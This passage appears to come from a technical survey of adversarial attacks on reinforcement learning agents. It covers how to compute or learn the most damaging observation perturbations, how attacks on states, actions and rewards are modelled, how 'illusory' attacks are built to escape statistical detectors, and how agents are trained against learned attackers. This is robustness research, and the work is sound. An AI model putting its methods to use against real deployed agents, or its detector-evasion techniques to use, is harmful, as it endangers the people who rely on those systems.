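To see that $\mathcal L$ is a contraction, take two tables $U$ and $V$ that differ by at most $d$ in every state. Let $\hat s$ be an observation that attains the minimum for $V$ in state $s$. The attacker could also show $\hat s$ if the values were $U$, so $(\mathcal L U)(s)$ is at most what $\hat s$ gives under $U$. That in turn exceeds what $\hat s$ gives under $V$ by at most $\gamma d$, because the two expressions differ only in the discounted values of the next states. Hence

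$$(\mathcal L U)(s)\le(\mathcal L V)(s)+\gamma d.$$

Exchanging $U$ and $V$ gives the same bound in the other direction, so the new tables differ by at most $\gamma d$. Exactly one table therefore satisfies $V=\mathcal L V$, and applying $\mathcal L$ repeatedly converges to it from any initial guess. Kaplowitz and colleagues still treat this equation as the standard way to evaluate a fixed memoryless policy in an SA-MDP.

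Suppose that every $B(s)$ contains the true state $s$ and that the initial guess is the nominal value function $V_\pi$. After $k$ applications of $\mathcal L$, the table holds the victim's values against an attacker who may falsify only the next $k$ observations, starting with the current one. These values never rise as $k$ grows, so each is an upper bound on the worst-case value.

If we start instead from $m/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, the values can only rise, and each is a lower bound on the worst-case value, which is the bound a safety guarantee requires. Running the iteration from both starting points gives an interval that contains the worst-case value, and each round multiplies its width by at most $\gamma$.

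### Computing the worst-case value

Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that evaluates a policy under the optimal attack by applying $\mathcal L$ until the values settle. The following version gives the same result with less arithmetic:

1. Set $V(s)=0$ for every state.
2. For every state and action, compute $q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big)$.
3. For every state, compute $\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\,q(s,a)$ for each $\hat s$ in $B(s)$, and make the smallest result the new $V(s)$.
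4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than a chosen threshold. The observations that attained the minimum in the last round are the attack.

Step 2 takes on the order of $|S|^2|A|$ operations and step 3 takes $|A|\sum_s|B(s)|$. No perturbation set has more than $|S|$ members, so a sweep takes on the order of $|S|^2|A|$ operations, the same as in ordinary value iteration. As printed, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues repeats the sum over next states for every observation, which takes $|S||A|\sum_s|B(s)|$ operations. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 allowed observations per state, the printed algorithm needs 500 million operations per sweep, while steps 2 and 3 need about 10.5 million.

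The stopping rule for ordinary value iteration applies here too, so a threshold of $\tau(1-\gamma)$ guarantees an error of at most $\tau$. Grand-Clément bounds the number of rounds this takes by

$$\left\lfloor\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{d_1}{\tau(1-\gamma)}\right\rfloor+1,$$

where $d_1$ is the largest change in the first round. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.01, this is at most 70 rounds for $\gamma=0.9$ and 922 for $\gamma=0.99$.

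Policy iteration finds an exact solution. It starts with any attack, computes the victim's values under that attack by solving the linear Bellman equations, and then switches each state to the observation that is worst for the victim under those values. It repeats these steps until no switch lowers a value. Because there are finitely many deterministic attacks and policy iteration never repeats one, it ends with an optimal attack.

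Linear programming is another exact method. Adapted to the attacker's side, the program in Grand-Clément's notes maximises $\sum_s V(s)$ subject to

$$V(s)\le\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big)\quad\text{for all } s \text{ and all } \hat s\in B(s).$$

Its solution is the worst-case value. Any other table that satisfies the constraints lies below the worst-case value in every state, so it is also a valid but weaker guarantee. An engineer can check such a table by substituting it into the inequalities, without trusting the software that produced it.

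The attack that keeps sending the grid-world agent into a trap came from Lemma 1. Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma=0.9$ for both the agent and the attacker, gave the attacker $+1$ whenever the agent hit a trap and $-1$ when it reached the goal, and reported the agent's reward under attack as minus infinity. That must be the undiscounted total, because if the agent loses at most 1 per step, its discounted return cannot fall below $-10$.

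### A short-sighted attack and the optimal one

An attack that minimises only the victim's next reward can fall far short of the best attack, as a small example shows. The discount factor is 0.9, and the victim is in state $X$. The attacker can show it the true state or one of two false observations, $F$ and $G$, and the victim responds to each of the three with a different action. Two of these actions lead to a state $Y$, where the victim earns 1 per step for ever. The third leads to a state $Z$, where it never earns anything. In $Y$ and $Z$ all actions have the same effect, so the attacker has no further influence.

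| Observation shown in $X$ | Reward now | Next state | Victim's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ (the truth) | 1 | $Y$ | $1+0.9\times 10=10$ |
| $F$ | 0 | $Y$ | $0+0.9\times 10=9$ |
| $G$ | 1 | $Z$ | $1+0.9\times 0=1$ |

The short-sighted attacker shows $F$, because that is the only observation that lowers the next reward. This reduces the victim's return by 1. The optimal attacker shows $G$, which leaves the next reward unchanged but reduces the victim's return by 9.

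Both false observations change the victim's behaviour by the same amount. The victim takes one action with certainty at $X$, another at $F$ and another at $G$, so $F$ and $G$ each shift its action distribution by a total variation distance of 1, the largest possible. An attack designed only to make the preferred action unlikely, such as the method of Huang and colleagues, succeeds completely with either observation, so its objective does not favour $G$.

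Value iteration from zero starts with the same mistake, much as it did with the machine, and picks $F$ in the first round. In the second round $Y$ is worth 1, so $F$ is worth 0.9 and still looks more damaging than $G$, which is worth 1. By the third round $Y$ is worth 1.9, which raises $F$ to 1.71, and the algorithm switches to $G$ for good.

### Why the victim's own action values can mislead

A better-informed attacker might rank observations by the victim's nominal action values, $Q_\pi(s,a)$. In the example, these are 10, 9 and 1 for the three actions, so the attacker would choose $G$. But these values are calculated as if the victim acts on true observations from the next step on, so they don't account for later attacks.

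We can add one more false observation, $H$, to the example. When the victim sees $H$ in state $X$, it earns nothing at this step and moves to a state $W$, where it stays forever. In $W$ it earns 1 per step if it sees the truth, but the attacker can show it an observation that makes it lose 1 per step instead. The nominal value of $W$ is 10, so $H$ appears to leave the victim with $0.9\times 10=9$ and looks as harmless as $F$. Under continued attack, $W$ is worth $-10$, so $H$ leaves the victim with $0.9\times(-10)=-9$. An attacker guided by nominal action values shows $G$, which lowers the victim's return by 9, while the optimal attack shows $H$ and lowers it by 19.

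The best observation to show in $X$ depends on how long the attack can last. An attacker who may falsify six observations in total should still show $G$, since five bad steps in $W$ do not make up for the rewards the victim earns there afterwards. If the attacker may falsify seven or more, showing $H$ does more damage.

The correct ranking uses the action values of the victim under attack. Russo and Proutiere show that the attacker's value for showing $\hat s$ in state $s$, and following $\nu$ afterwards, is

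$$-\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\,Q_{\pi\circ\nu}(s,a).$$

They call the earlier gradient attacks a first-order approximation of an optimal attack, because those attacks rely on the unattacked policy or its action values and do not optimise over whole trajectories. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) also finds that attacks based on a policy's action values are sub-par, and points to the attack MDP for optimal attacks.

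In the formula, the victim chooses its action at the false state $\hat s$, but the action takes effect in the true state $s$. In the appendix to their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues correct an earlier attack by Pattanaik and colleagues on this point. That attack followed the gradient of $Q(s,\pi(s))$ with respect to both appearances of $s$, as if the victim were moving to the false state. The corrected attack keeps the first argument of $Q$ fixed at the true state and varies only the observation that the policy receives.

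They also tried the attack on agents whose training produces state values but no action values, by searching for an observation with a low value. This usually did little damage, because a state can have a low value even when the action that suits it would do no harm in the true state.

### Fewer choices than observations

For image-based agents, the main difficulty is the number of possible observations. The Pong player that Tretschk and colleagues attacked receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values. If the attacker may raise or lower each value by one grey level or leave it alone, there are up to $3^{28{,}224}$ allowed observations for a single true state, a number with more than 13,000 digits. The minimum in $\mathcal L$ still exists, but nobody can find it by trying every observation. Likewise, according to the abstract of *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, treating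 the agent as part of the environment can find the optimal attack but may become intractable when the state space is large.

Most of these observations are duplicates from the attacker's point of view. An observation matters only through the action probabilities it produces, so two observations with the same $\pi(\cdot|\hat s)$ have the same effect in every true state where the attacker may show both. If the victim is deterministic, the attacker in effect chooses one of the actions that some allowed observation can trigger, as *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* shows. The Pong player has six actions, so the attacker never has more than six different choices per step:

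$$(\mathcal L V)(s)=\min_{a\in A_B(s)}\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big),\qquad A_B(s)=\{\pi(\hat s):\hat s\in B(s)\}.$$

This divides the attacker's work into two parts: planning which action to make the victim take, and searching for an allowed observation that triggers it. The planning problem has no more actions than the original game. The search has to work with the victim's network and may miss an allowed observation that would trigger the action. If it does, the attack is weaker than the optimal one, and the victim's return is only an upper bound on the worst-case value.

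## Attackers and victims beyond the basic model

The attack MDP describes an attacker who alters only observations, wants only to lower the victim's return, and faces a victim without memory. McMahan and colleagues drop all three restrictions and still obtain an ordinary Markov decision process, which they call the meta-MDP.

### Four points of attack in one step

Information passes between the victim and its environment four times in each step, and McMahan and colleagues let the attacker intervene each time:

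| Moment | What the attacker knows | What it may replace | Allowed replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s$ | the state | $B(s)$ |
| 2 | $s,o$ | the observation | $B(s,o)$ |
| 3 | $s,o,a$ | the victim's action | $B(s,o,a)$ |
| 4 | $s,o,a,r$ | the reward | $B(s,o,a,r)$ |

Replacing the state actually moves the victim, so its action takes effect in a different state. Replacing the action makes the environment execute an action the victim did not choose. Replacing the reward changes only the feedback the victim receives.

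The attacker now makes up to four decisions per step, and the best choice at each moment can depend on what has already happened within the step. The state of the meta-MDP therefore records exactly the entries in the second column, including any replacements made so far. When the next step begins, the attacker needs to remember only the new state. The attacker's reward is $g(s,a,r)$ at the fourth moment and zero at the other three, where $g$ expresses the attacker's goal and $r$ is the reward that the victim actually receives. Setting $g=-r$ gives an attacker that aims to minimize the victim's return.

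One step of the environment takes four steps of the meta-MDP, so the discount factor becomes $\gamma^{1/4}$, about 0.974 for $\gamma=0.9$. The attacker's reward arrives three meta-MDP steps after the environment step begins, which multiplies the attacker's whole return by $\gamma^{3/4}$. This factor is the same for every attack, so it does not change which attack is best, but matching the values exactly requires dividing $g$ by $\gamma^{3/4}$. Kaplowitz and colleagues similarly divide rewards by $\sqrt\gamma$ when they split a step in two.

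The SA-MDP is the special case in which the observation is the state itself and the attacker cannot change the true state, action or reward. The attacker chooses only which observation to show, and merging the four moments into one gives the transition probabilities of Lemma 1. One advantage of keeping the moments separate, even in this case, is that the meta-MDP records the victim's action, so its reward does not require the averaging in Lemma 1.

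The separation also helps in linear environments, where each transition probability is the inner product of a known feature vector for the current state and action and a second vector for the next state. Learning algorithms use this structure when there are too many states to list. Lemma 1 multiplies the victim's action probabilities by the environment's transition probabilities, so the attack MDP is quadratic even if both factors are linear. Each transition of the meta-MDP involves only one of these factors, and McMahan and colleagues prove that the meta-MDP stays linear, with at most one dimension more than the larger of the two factors.

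They also prove that planning finds an optimal attack in polynomial time, and that learning finds one from a polynomial number of samples, if the rewards take finitely many values or the attacker cannot alter them. The condition is needed because the meta-MDP's state at the fourth moment includes the reward. With 100 states, 100 observations, 5 actions and 3 possible rewards, the meta-MDP has at most 210,100 states, which is manageable. The guarantee is weak for a victim that sees images, because the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels.

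McMahan and colleagues compare the points of attack in a ten-by-ten grid with lava. Without an attack, the victim reaches the far corner early enough to collect a return of 3 within 20 steps. Each entry into a lava cell reduces the return by 20. The attacker can intervene only in two corner regions. The best attack on observations lowers the return to $-100$, and the best attack on actions lowers it to $-160$. An attacker who can choose any action for a memoryless victim can always do at least as much damage as one who alters its observations, because a false observation does harm only through the action it triggers. Changing the victim's actual position did the least harm in this grid, with a return of 0, because a victim dropped into lava immediately walked out.

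### Goals other than the lowest return

An attacker may want the victim to take a particular action $\pi^\dagger(s)$ in each state $s$. McMahan and colleagues set $g$ to 1 when the victim takes that action and to 0 otherwise. If the attacker can change only the observations, the expected reward for showing $\hat s$ in state $s$ is $\pi(\pi^\dagger(s)|\hat s)$, the probability that the false observation triggers the desired action. Maximising this probability at every step is again short-sighted, because the optimal attack may accept a lower chance of success now to bring the victim to states where the desired actions are easier to trigger.

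Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, study victims with a safety limit. Each transition has a cost as well as a reward, and the victim's policy maximizes reward while keeping its expected discounted cost below a threshold. A self-driving car, for instance, might earn reward for reaching its destination quickly and incur cost for collisions. They call an attack effective if it raises the expected cost, and stealthy if it does not lower the reward, since a sudden drop in reward might reveal the attack.

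Liu and colleagues propose two attackers against a victim that must keep its cost within a safety limit. One maximises the victim's cost. The other maximises its reward, which also makes an optimal victim unsafe if the perturbation sets are large enough for the attacker to raise the reward at all. An optimal victim already earns the highest reward possible within the limit, so if false observations make it earn more, the victim and attacker together must be acting as a policy that exceeds the limit. Liu and colleagues also prove, for a slightly enlarged class of policies, that whenever unsafe policies would earn more, an optimal victim has a cost equal to the limit, so any additional cost violates it.

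Both attackers change only the reward of the attack MDP, so each has a deterministic optimal attack, as Liu and colleagues prove. The practical versions of these attackers rank false observations by the unattacked victim's action values, so they can fall short of the optimal attacks.

The attacker may instead want to maximise the cost under an explicit constraint that keeps the reward above some level. This is a constrained Markov decision process, which linear programming can still solve, but the best memoryless attack may now have to randomise. Suppose one observation makes the victim incur a cost of 1 and earn nothing at every step, another makes it incur no cost and earn 2, and the attacker must keep the average reward at 1 or more per step. Showing only the first observation violates the constraint, and showing only the second causes no cost. Choosing between them with a fair coin at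 each step satisfies the constraint and causes an average cost of 0.5.

### Attack limits and the victim's memory

Other extensions need a larger state. Take an attacker who may falsify at most $K$ observations per episode. Whether a deception is worthwhile now depends on how many remain, so the state becomes the pair $(s,k)$, where $k$ is the number left. Write $V_k(s)$ for the victim's value against an attacker with $k$ deceptions left, and let

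$$q_k(s,\hat s)=\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_k(s')\big).$$

Then $V_0$ is the nominal value, and for $k\ge 1$

$$V_k(s)=\min\Big\{q_k(s,s),\ \min_{\hat s\in B(s)}q_{k-1}(s,\hat s)\Big\}.$$

At each step, the attacker either shows the victim the true state and keeps its $k$ deceptions, or uses one. Finding $V_1$, then $V_2$ and so on requires solving $K$ problems of the original size. This gives an exact answer to the question of when to attack, which Lin and colleagues and Kos and Song approached with heuristics in 2017.

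For the machine that breaks in overdrive, with the same overdrive probabilities as before (0.1 at the true observation and 0.3 at the false one), each added deception lowers the value of the running machine. The value is 5.79 without an attack, 4.95 against one deception, 4.42 against two and 4.08 against three, and it approaches 3.51 as the number grows. The attacker should use its deceptions at once, because the machine may break by itself while the attacker waits.

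A limit on how fast the perturbation may change works in the same way. Suppose an intruder can shift a car's position reading by up to three metres in either direction along the road, but by no more than half a metre from one step to the next, so that the position never seems to jump. The observations the intruder can show depend on the previous shift, so the state has to include that shift. If shifts come in multiples of half a metre, there are 13 of them, and the attack MDP has 13 times as many states. Adding the previous shift to the state is enough when the victim's policy is fixed. Kaplowitz and colleagues cite work that models perturbations coupled over time as a partially observable game, a complication that arises when the victim also chooses its policy.

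Victims with memory need the same treatment. If the victim's memory holds $m$, it takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|m,\hat s)$ and then updates its memory to $u(m,\hat s,a)$. The pair $(s,m)$ follows a Markov process for each choice of $\hat s$:

$$\hat p\big((s',m')\,|\,(s,m),\hat s\big)=\sum_{a:\,u(m,\hat s,a)=m'}\pi(a|m,\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a).$$

An attacker who knows the update rule and sees the victim's actions can keep its own copy of $m$. To attack optimally, it may show an observation that does no immediate harm, because the victim will store it and misread a later one.

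Atari agents are a common example, since they usually receive the last four frames together. If the attacker can alter only the newest frame, the state includes the other three, with any earlier alterations. McMahan and colleagues show that the size of the meta-MDP remains polynomial in the sizes of the environment and the victim's policy, where the policy is written as a table from memories to action probabilities. That table can be very large, because a victim that remembers its last $n$ observations has up to $|S|^n$ different memories.

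### Independent choices

The reduction works because the attacker's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. Robust Markov decision processes rely on the same property, called rectangularity. A set of attacks is rectangular if, for any two permitted attacks, following one in some states and the other in the rest is always a permitted attack. Value iteration needs this property because it finds the most damaging observation for each state separately and then combines them. A limit on the number of deceptions makes the attacker's later choices depend on its earlier ones, but the choices are independent again in the enlarged state $(s,k)$.

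Grand-Clément gives the same argument for a fixed policy in a robust Markov decision process. If the permitted sets of transition probabilities are rectangular, an opponent who chooses the worst probabilities for the victim is solving a Markov decision process, and the opponent's value is minus the victim's. Grand-Clément also shows that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that guarantees such convenient properties.

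A badly calibrated sensor violates the assumption that the attacker can choose the perturbation in each state independently. Suppose a position sensor is shifted one metre to the left or right before an episode and stays that way. A left shift is dangerous beside one wall and a right shift beside the other. Value iteration would use the worse shift beside each wall and compute a value lower than either fixed shift can cause. This value is still a valid lower bound, but it is unnecessarily pessimistic. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) describes the same effect for uncertain transition probabilities, where value iteration solves the problem for a larger, rectangular uncertainty set.

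With only two possible shifts, one can evaluate the victim under each and take the lower value. In general, tied choices make the worst case NP-hard to compute, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Grand-Clément proves this for transition probabilities with an argument from Joel Goh and coauthors, and it is easy to restate for observations:

1. Take a directed graph with $n$ vertices and make each vertex a state. The victim always moves to the vertex it sees, and earns 1 whenever it is at its starting vertex.
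2. At each vertex, the attacker may show that vertex itself or any vertex to which an arrow leads. It may not show the same observation at two different vertices.
3. Every deterministic attack that obeys these rules sends the victim round a closed loop through its starting vertex. A loop of length $L$ gives a return of $1/(1-\gamma^L)$, so longer loops are worse for the victim.
4. The return can be as low as $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ only if some loop passes through all $n$ vertices exactly once. Deciding whether a graph contains such a loop, known as a Hamiltonian cycle, is a classic NP-hard problem.

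This problem is hard only because of the ban on repeated observations. Without the ban, value iteration solves it quickly. Enlarging the state would not help much, because the state would have to record which observation the attacker has already assigned to which vertex, and the number of possible records grows exponentially.

Li, Kuhn and Sutter conclude from an earlier hardness theorem of this kind that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can reach an accuracy of $\tau$ in time polynomial in the problem size and $\log(1/\tau)$, as value iteration does for a fixed discount factor. They give a randomised method that finds the true worst case slowly, and a faster method whose error grows as the permitted set gets further from rectangular.

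### Attacks that have to escape detection

A perturbation set limits each observation separately, but a victim could still notice that its observations as a whole do not behave as they should. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, therefore limit how far the attack may change the distribution of everything the victim sees and does during an episode. Let $P_0$ be this distribution without an attack and $P_\nu$ the distribution under the attack $\nu$. The attacker minimises the victim's expected return subject to

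$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_\nu)=\sum_{h}P_0(h)\log\frac{P_0(h)}{P_\nu(h)}\le\kappa,$$

where $h$ runs over all possible records of observations and actions. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, limits how well any statistical test can tell the two distributions apart. If it is zero, no test can do better than guessing.

The simplest example lasts a single step. The environment starts in one of two states, with probabilities $1/3$ and $2/3$, and the victim has to choose the action that suits the state. Without an attack, its expected return is 1. An unrestricted attacker always shows the wrong state and lowers the return to 0, but the victim then sees the first state in two thirds of the episodes instead of one third. To leave these frequencies unchanged, the attacker can lie always in the first state and half the time in the second. With the rewards in the example, the expected return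 is then $1/6$.

This departs from the plain reduction in two ways. The attacker's choices in different states are linked, because it can lie in the first state only if it also lies in the second at a matching rate. It must also randomise, since the only deterministic attack that preserves the frequencies is to report the true state. Over longer episodes, whether an observation looks suspicious depends on everything the victim has seen before, so the attacker's state must include the victim's whole history. Even with that history included, the problem is not an ordinary constrained Markov decision process because, as Franzmeyer and colleagues point out, the divergence depends on the probabilities of entire trajectories and is not a discounted sum of single-step costs.

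Their learning algorithm adds the divergence to the attacker's objective as a penalty. It raises the penalty's weight while the attack is too conspicuous and lowers it otherwise. Computing the divergence exactly would require averaging over all the true states consistent with a given record, so the algorithm instead uses an upper bound that is a sum of single-step terms.

They also construct completely undetectable attacks by hand. The attacker invents a plausible starting observation and uses the environment's real transition probabilities to simulate what would follow. The victim in effect plays in this simulation, but its actions change the real environment.

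In four simulated control tasks, an automatic detector with a 3% false alarm rate caught almost all SA-MDP attacks with a large perturbation budget, but very few illusory attacks. The SA-MDP attacks did more damage when detection was ignored. When Franzmeyer and colleagues counted the damage as zero in every episode that the detector flagged, the illusory attacks did the most. An optimal attack in the SA-MDP is therefore not necessarily the most dangerous one for a victim with a detector.

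If the attacker knows how the detector works, the plain reduction applies again. The detector in these experiments keeps a running score and reports an attack when the score crosses a threshold. The score and anything else the detector stores become part of the victim's memory, and an alarm can end the episode. A limit on the divergence is necessary only if the attack must escape detection by every possible test.

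### How much alteration a policy can tolerate

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which the victim already expects imperfect observations because its policy is for a partially observable Markov decision process. When a sensor drifts or wears out, the observation probabilities differ from those the policy was designed for. Kraske and colleagues look for the largest change under which the policy's value stays above a chosen level, rather than the loss in value from a given change.

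Each observation probability can change by at most $\beta$, and observations that were previously impossible remain impossible. A larger $\beta$ permits every change that a smaller one does, so the worst-case value cannot rise as $\beta$ grows. Bisection can therefore find the largest tolerable $\beta$ by testing the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 1, keeping the half that contains the answer, and repeating. A precision of one ten-millionth takes 24 tests. The same search would find the largest tolerable perturbation budget in an SA-MDP, with one run of value iteration per test.

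Each test requires a worst-case evaluation, and its difficulty depends on which factors can affect the altered probabilities. In the version that Kraske and colleagues call "sticky", the probabilities depend only on the state and the action and stay fixed for the whole episode. In the "non-sticky" version, they may also vary with the history.

For example, suppose a rover has to choose between a sandy corridor and a longer, safe route, and it measures first the size of the grains and then their texture. The corridor is passable if the grains are large and smooth or small and angular. Suppose they are large and angular, so that the rover would get stuck. If it has read the size correctly, a false reading of "smooth" sends it into the corridor. If it has misread the size as small, the same false reading sends it onto the safe route. An alteration that varies with the history can do the most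 harm in both cases, but a fixed one can't, because it has to use the same texture probabilities in each.

The fixed version is therefore a problem with tied choices, and Kraske and colleagues show that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P = NP. The varying version is rectangular. If the policy is a finite-state controller, whose memory has finitely many nodes, the worst alteration needs to depend only on the current node, so the evaluation takes polynomial time. The result also bounds the worst case in the fixed version, because an opponent with more freedom can do at least as much harm.

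In a benchmark where an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, changing the probabilities by only 0.0031 reduces the policy's value by 5%. In another, where a rover collects rocks on a five-by-five grid, the same loss requires a change of 0.14, and no permitted change lowers the value by more than 35%. Within the limits found for the varying version, random sampling found fixed alterations that did nearly the same damage, so the easier calculation, which allows varying alterations, lost little or no precision on these benchmarks. The largest instance, with 16,385 states and a controller of 47 nodes, took about half an hour.

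### Where the reduction fails

All these extensions require the attacker to know enough to predict, at least in probability, how the victim will respond and what will follow. A victim that keeps learning during the attack can violate this requirement. If the attacker knows the learning rule and sees all the data the victim learns from, the victim's current parameters are just a very large memory, and the reduction still holds in principle. If the victim learns from data the attacker does not see, or updates its parameters with hidden random choices, the same observation can trigger different responses for reasons the attacker cannot track. When the attacker learns over many episodes, McMahan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the victim uses the same fixed policy in every episode. The reduction also fails if the victim chooses its policy in response to the attack.

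An attacker that cannot see the true state has a similar problem. McMahan and colleagues require the attacker to see everything that passes between victim and environment, although it needs to remember only the current step if the victim has no memory. An attacker that cannot tell some states apart must treat them all the same way, so it cannot choose its attack for each one separately. It can do better by remembering what it has seen and estimating the victim's state, but it then faces a partially observable Markov decision process. Kraske and colleagues note that finding an optimal policy for such a process is NP-hard over a finite horizon and undecidable in the worst case.

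## Learning the attack by reinforcement learning and training against it

Value iteration stores one number for each state, so it can solve the attack MDP only when there are few enough states to list. The state of a simulated robot is a list of continuous readings, such as joint angles and speeds. If we divided each reading into only ten intervals, Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 readings, would have $10^{11}$ states, and Ant, a four-legged one with 111, would have $10^{111}$. Value iteration also needs the transition probabilities, but a physics simulator only produces one next state at a time. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues therefore gave up exact planning and trained a neural network to act as the attacker in the attack MDP.

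### A neural network as the attacker

The network receives the true state $s$ and gives a probability distribution over perturbations $\Delta$, which have one entry for each reading. Each step of the attacker's training runs as follows:

1. Draw $\Delta$ from $\nu_\phi(\cdot|s)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's weights.
2. Project $s+\Delta$ into the perturbation set $B(s)$. If $B(s)$ limits the change in each reading to $\varepsilon$, this means clipping every entry of $\Delta$ to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
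3. Show the result to the victim, which acts on it. The environment moves to $s'$ and pays the victim a reward $r$.
4. Store $(s,\Delta,-r,s')$ as the attacker's experience.

After each batch of steps, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can be used to update $\phi$ to raise the attacker's return. Zhang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes choices more likely if they turned out better than expected, but limits how much the policy can change in one update. The projection replaces the penalty $C$ in Lemma 1, since it prevents the attacker from showing a forbidden observation.

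In its simplest form, the estimated gradient of the attacker's expected return $J$ from $N$ episodes is

$$\nabla_\phi J\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_t \nabla_\phi\log\nu_\phi(\Delta_t^n|s_t^n)\,G_t^n,$$

where $G_t^n$ is minus the victim's discounted return from step $t$ of episode $n$ onwards. The only derivative here is that of the attacker's own network, because the victim counts as part of the environment. The attacker therefore doesn't need the victim's weights, unlike the gradient attacks of 2017. It does need to see the true state and the rewards, to control the observations, and to run the victim for many episodes. A developer who tests an agent in a simulator has all of this. An intruder with one chance at a real car does not.

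Zhang and colleagues call their attack "optimal", in quotation marks, because training a neural network may not find the best solution. Any attack $\hat\nu$ that obeys the limits satisfies

$$V_{\pi\circ\hat\nu}(s)\ \ge\ \min_\nu V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s),$$

so a learned attack gives only an upper estimate of the worst-case value. A low score under attack shows that the victim is weak. A high score may only show that the attacker trained badly.

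### Results on four robots

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, which earn reward mainly by moving forwards. The victims were ordinary agents trained with PPO. The strongest earlier attack on them was robust Sarsa, from the 2020 paper. It first learns action values that change little when the observation changes slightly, and then follows their gradient to an observation that triggers a low-valued action. The scores are average total rewards over 50 episodes:

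| Robot | Readings | Budget $\varepsilon$ | No attack | Random noise | Robust Sarsa | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 1336 | 1086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | 268 | −872 |

Random noise of the same size reduced Ant's reward by less than a tenth. Robust Sarsa brought Ant and HalfCheetah almost to a halt, and the learned attack made them run backwards, which is why their scores are negative. The gap between the two attacks was much smaller on Hopper and Walker2d, where an episode ends when the robot falls over. Once an attacker can make the robot fall early, it probably has little more to gain.

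The comparison somewhat favours the learned attack. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers with different settings against each victim and reported the most damaging one, while robust Sarsa had 30 settings. Taking the lowest of many noisy averages also makes the victim's score look slightly lower than it is. Both effects are far too small to explain a difference of more than 1,100 points on Ant, where the standard error of the average is about 60.

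### Attacks on images

For Ant, the attacker chooses 111 numbers at every step. For an Atari player with 28,224 brightness values as input, it would have to choose 28,224. Its only feedback is one number per step, which doesn't show which pixels mattered. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2022) therefore has the learning algorithm choose only how to change the victim's policy, which is a smaller problem. The algorithm picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities or, if the victim is deterministic, an action to trigger. A gradient search through the victim's network then looks for the allowed observation that pushes the victim furthest that way. Looking for the largest shift is enough because, with the values of later states fixed, the victim's value in a state is linear in its action probabilities there, so if a small shift in some direction does harm, a larger one does more.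 The best choice of directions thus gives an optimal attack, provided that the gradient search always succeeds. However, the attacker now needs the victim's weights.

### How far learned attacks are from optimal

On Atari games, a learned attack that chose the pixels directly made the victims look much more robust than a policy-space attack trained for equally long. The direct attack lowered a Pong player's score only from 21 to 20 and left a Freeway player's score at 34. The policy-space attack lowered the Pong score to −21, the worst possible, and the Freeway score to 9. In Pong, it could change each pixel by at most 0.0002 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

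The policy-space attack was also stronger on three of the four robots. It lowered Ant's score to −2580, compared with −872 for the direct attack, and Hopper's to 160, compared with 636. On HalfCheetah the direct attack did more damage, lowering the score to −660, compared with −356 for the policy-space attack. Each method therefore failed to find the strongest possible attack on at least one robot. The same problem appeared in the 2021 experiments, where robust Sarsa lowered the average score more than the supposedly optimal attack did in 5 of the 28 combinations of robot and training method. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

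Changing the algorithm that trains the attacker can matter more than changing the attack. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) trained direct attackers with both PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and favours random policies. One Walker2d victim that had been trained to resist attacks scored 4101 against the PPO attacker but only 293 against the SAC attacker. PPO produced the stronger attack on an ordinary Hopper victim, which scored 871 against the PPO attacker and 2828 against the SAC attacker.

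The best settings for an attacker also differ from victim to victim. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained policy-space attackers with 432 settings against agents trained with six defensive methods. The strongest 5% of settings overlapped little between agents. A researcher who copies the attacker's settings from an earlier paper may therefore conclude that a new defence works when the attacker is merely badly tuned.

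### Alternating training

If a network can learn to attack an agent, the agent can also practise against it. Zhang and colleagues call this alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA. The agent's policy is now no longer fixed, and training repeats two steps:

1. Hold the attacker fixed, let the agent act on altered observations for a batch of experience, and update the agent to earn more.
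2. Hold the agent fixed, collect a new batch, and update the attacker so that the agent earns less.

In the second step the attacker faces an attack MDP, but one batch is far too little to solve it before the agent changes again. There is therefore no guarantee that training ends with the best policy against its own strongest attacker. The agent learns from the altered observations it received. It performed worse when Zhang and colleagues trained it on the true states instead.

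They compared feedforward agents, which see only the current observation, with recurrent agents, which carry a memory from step to step and can use it to judge whether an observation is plausible. The attackers of recurrent agents were also recurrent, because the state of the attack MDP must include the victim's memory when the victim has one. They also trained some agents with a smoothness penalty, which discourages the policy from changing its actions much within $B(s)$.

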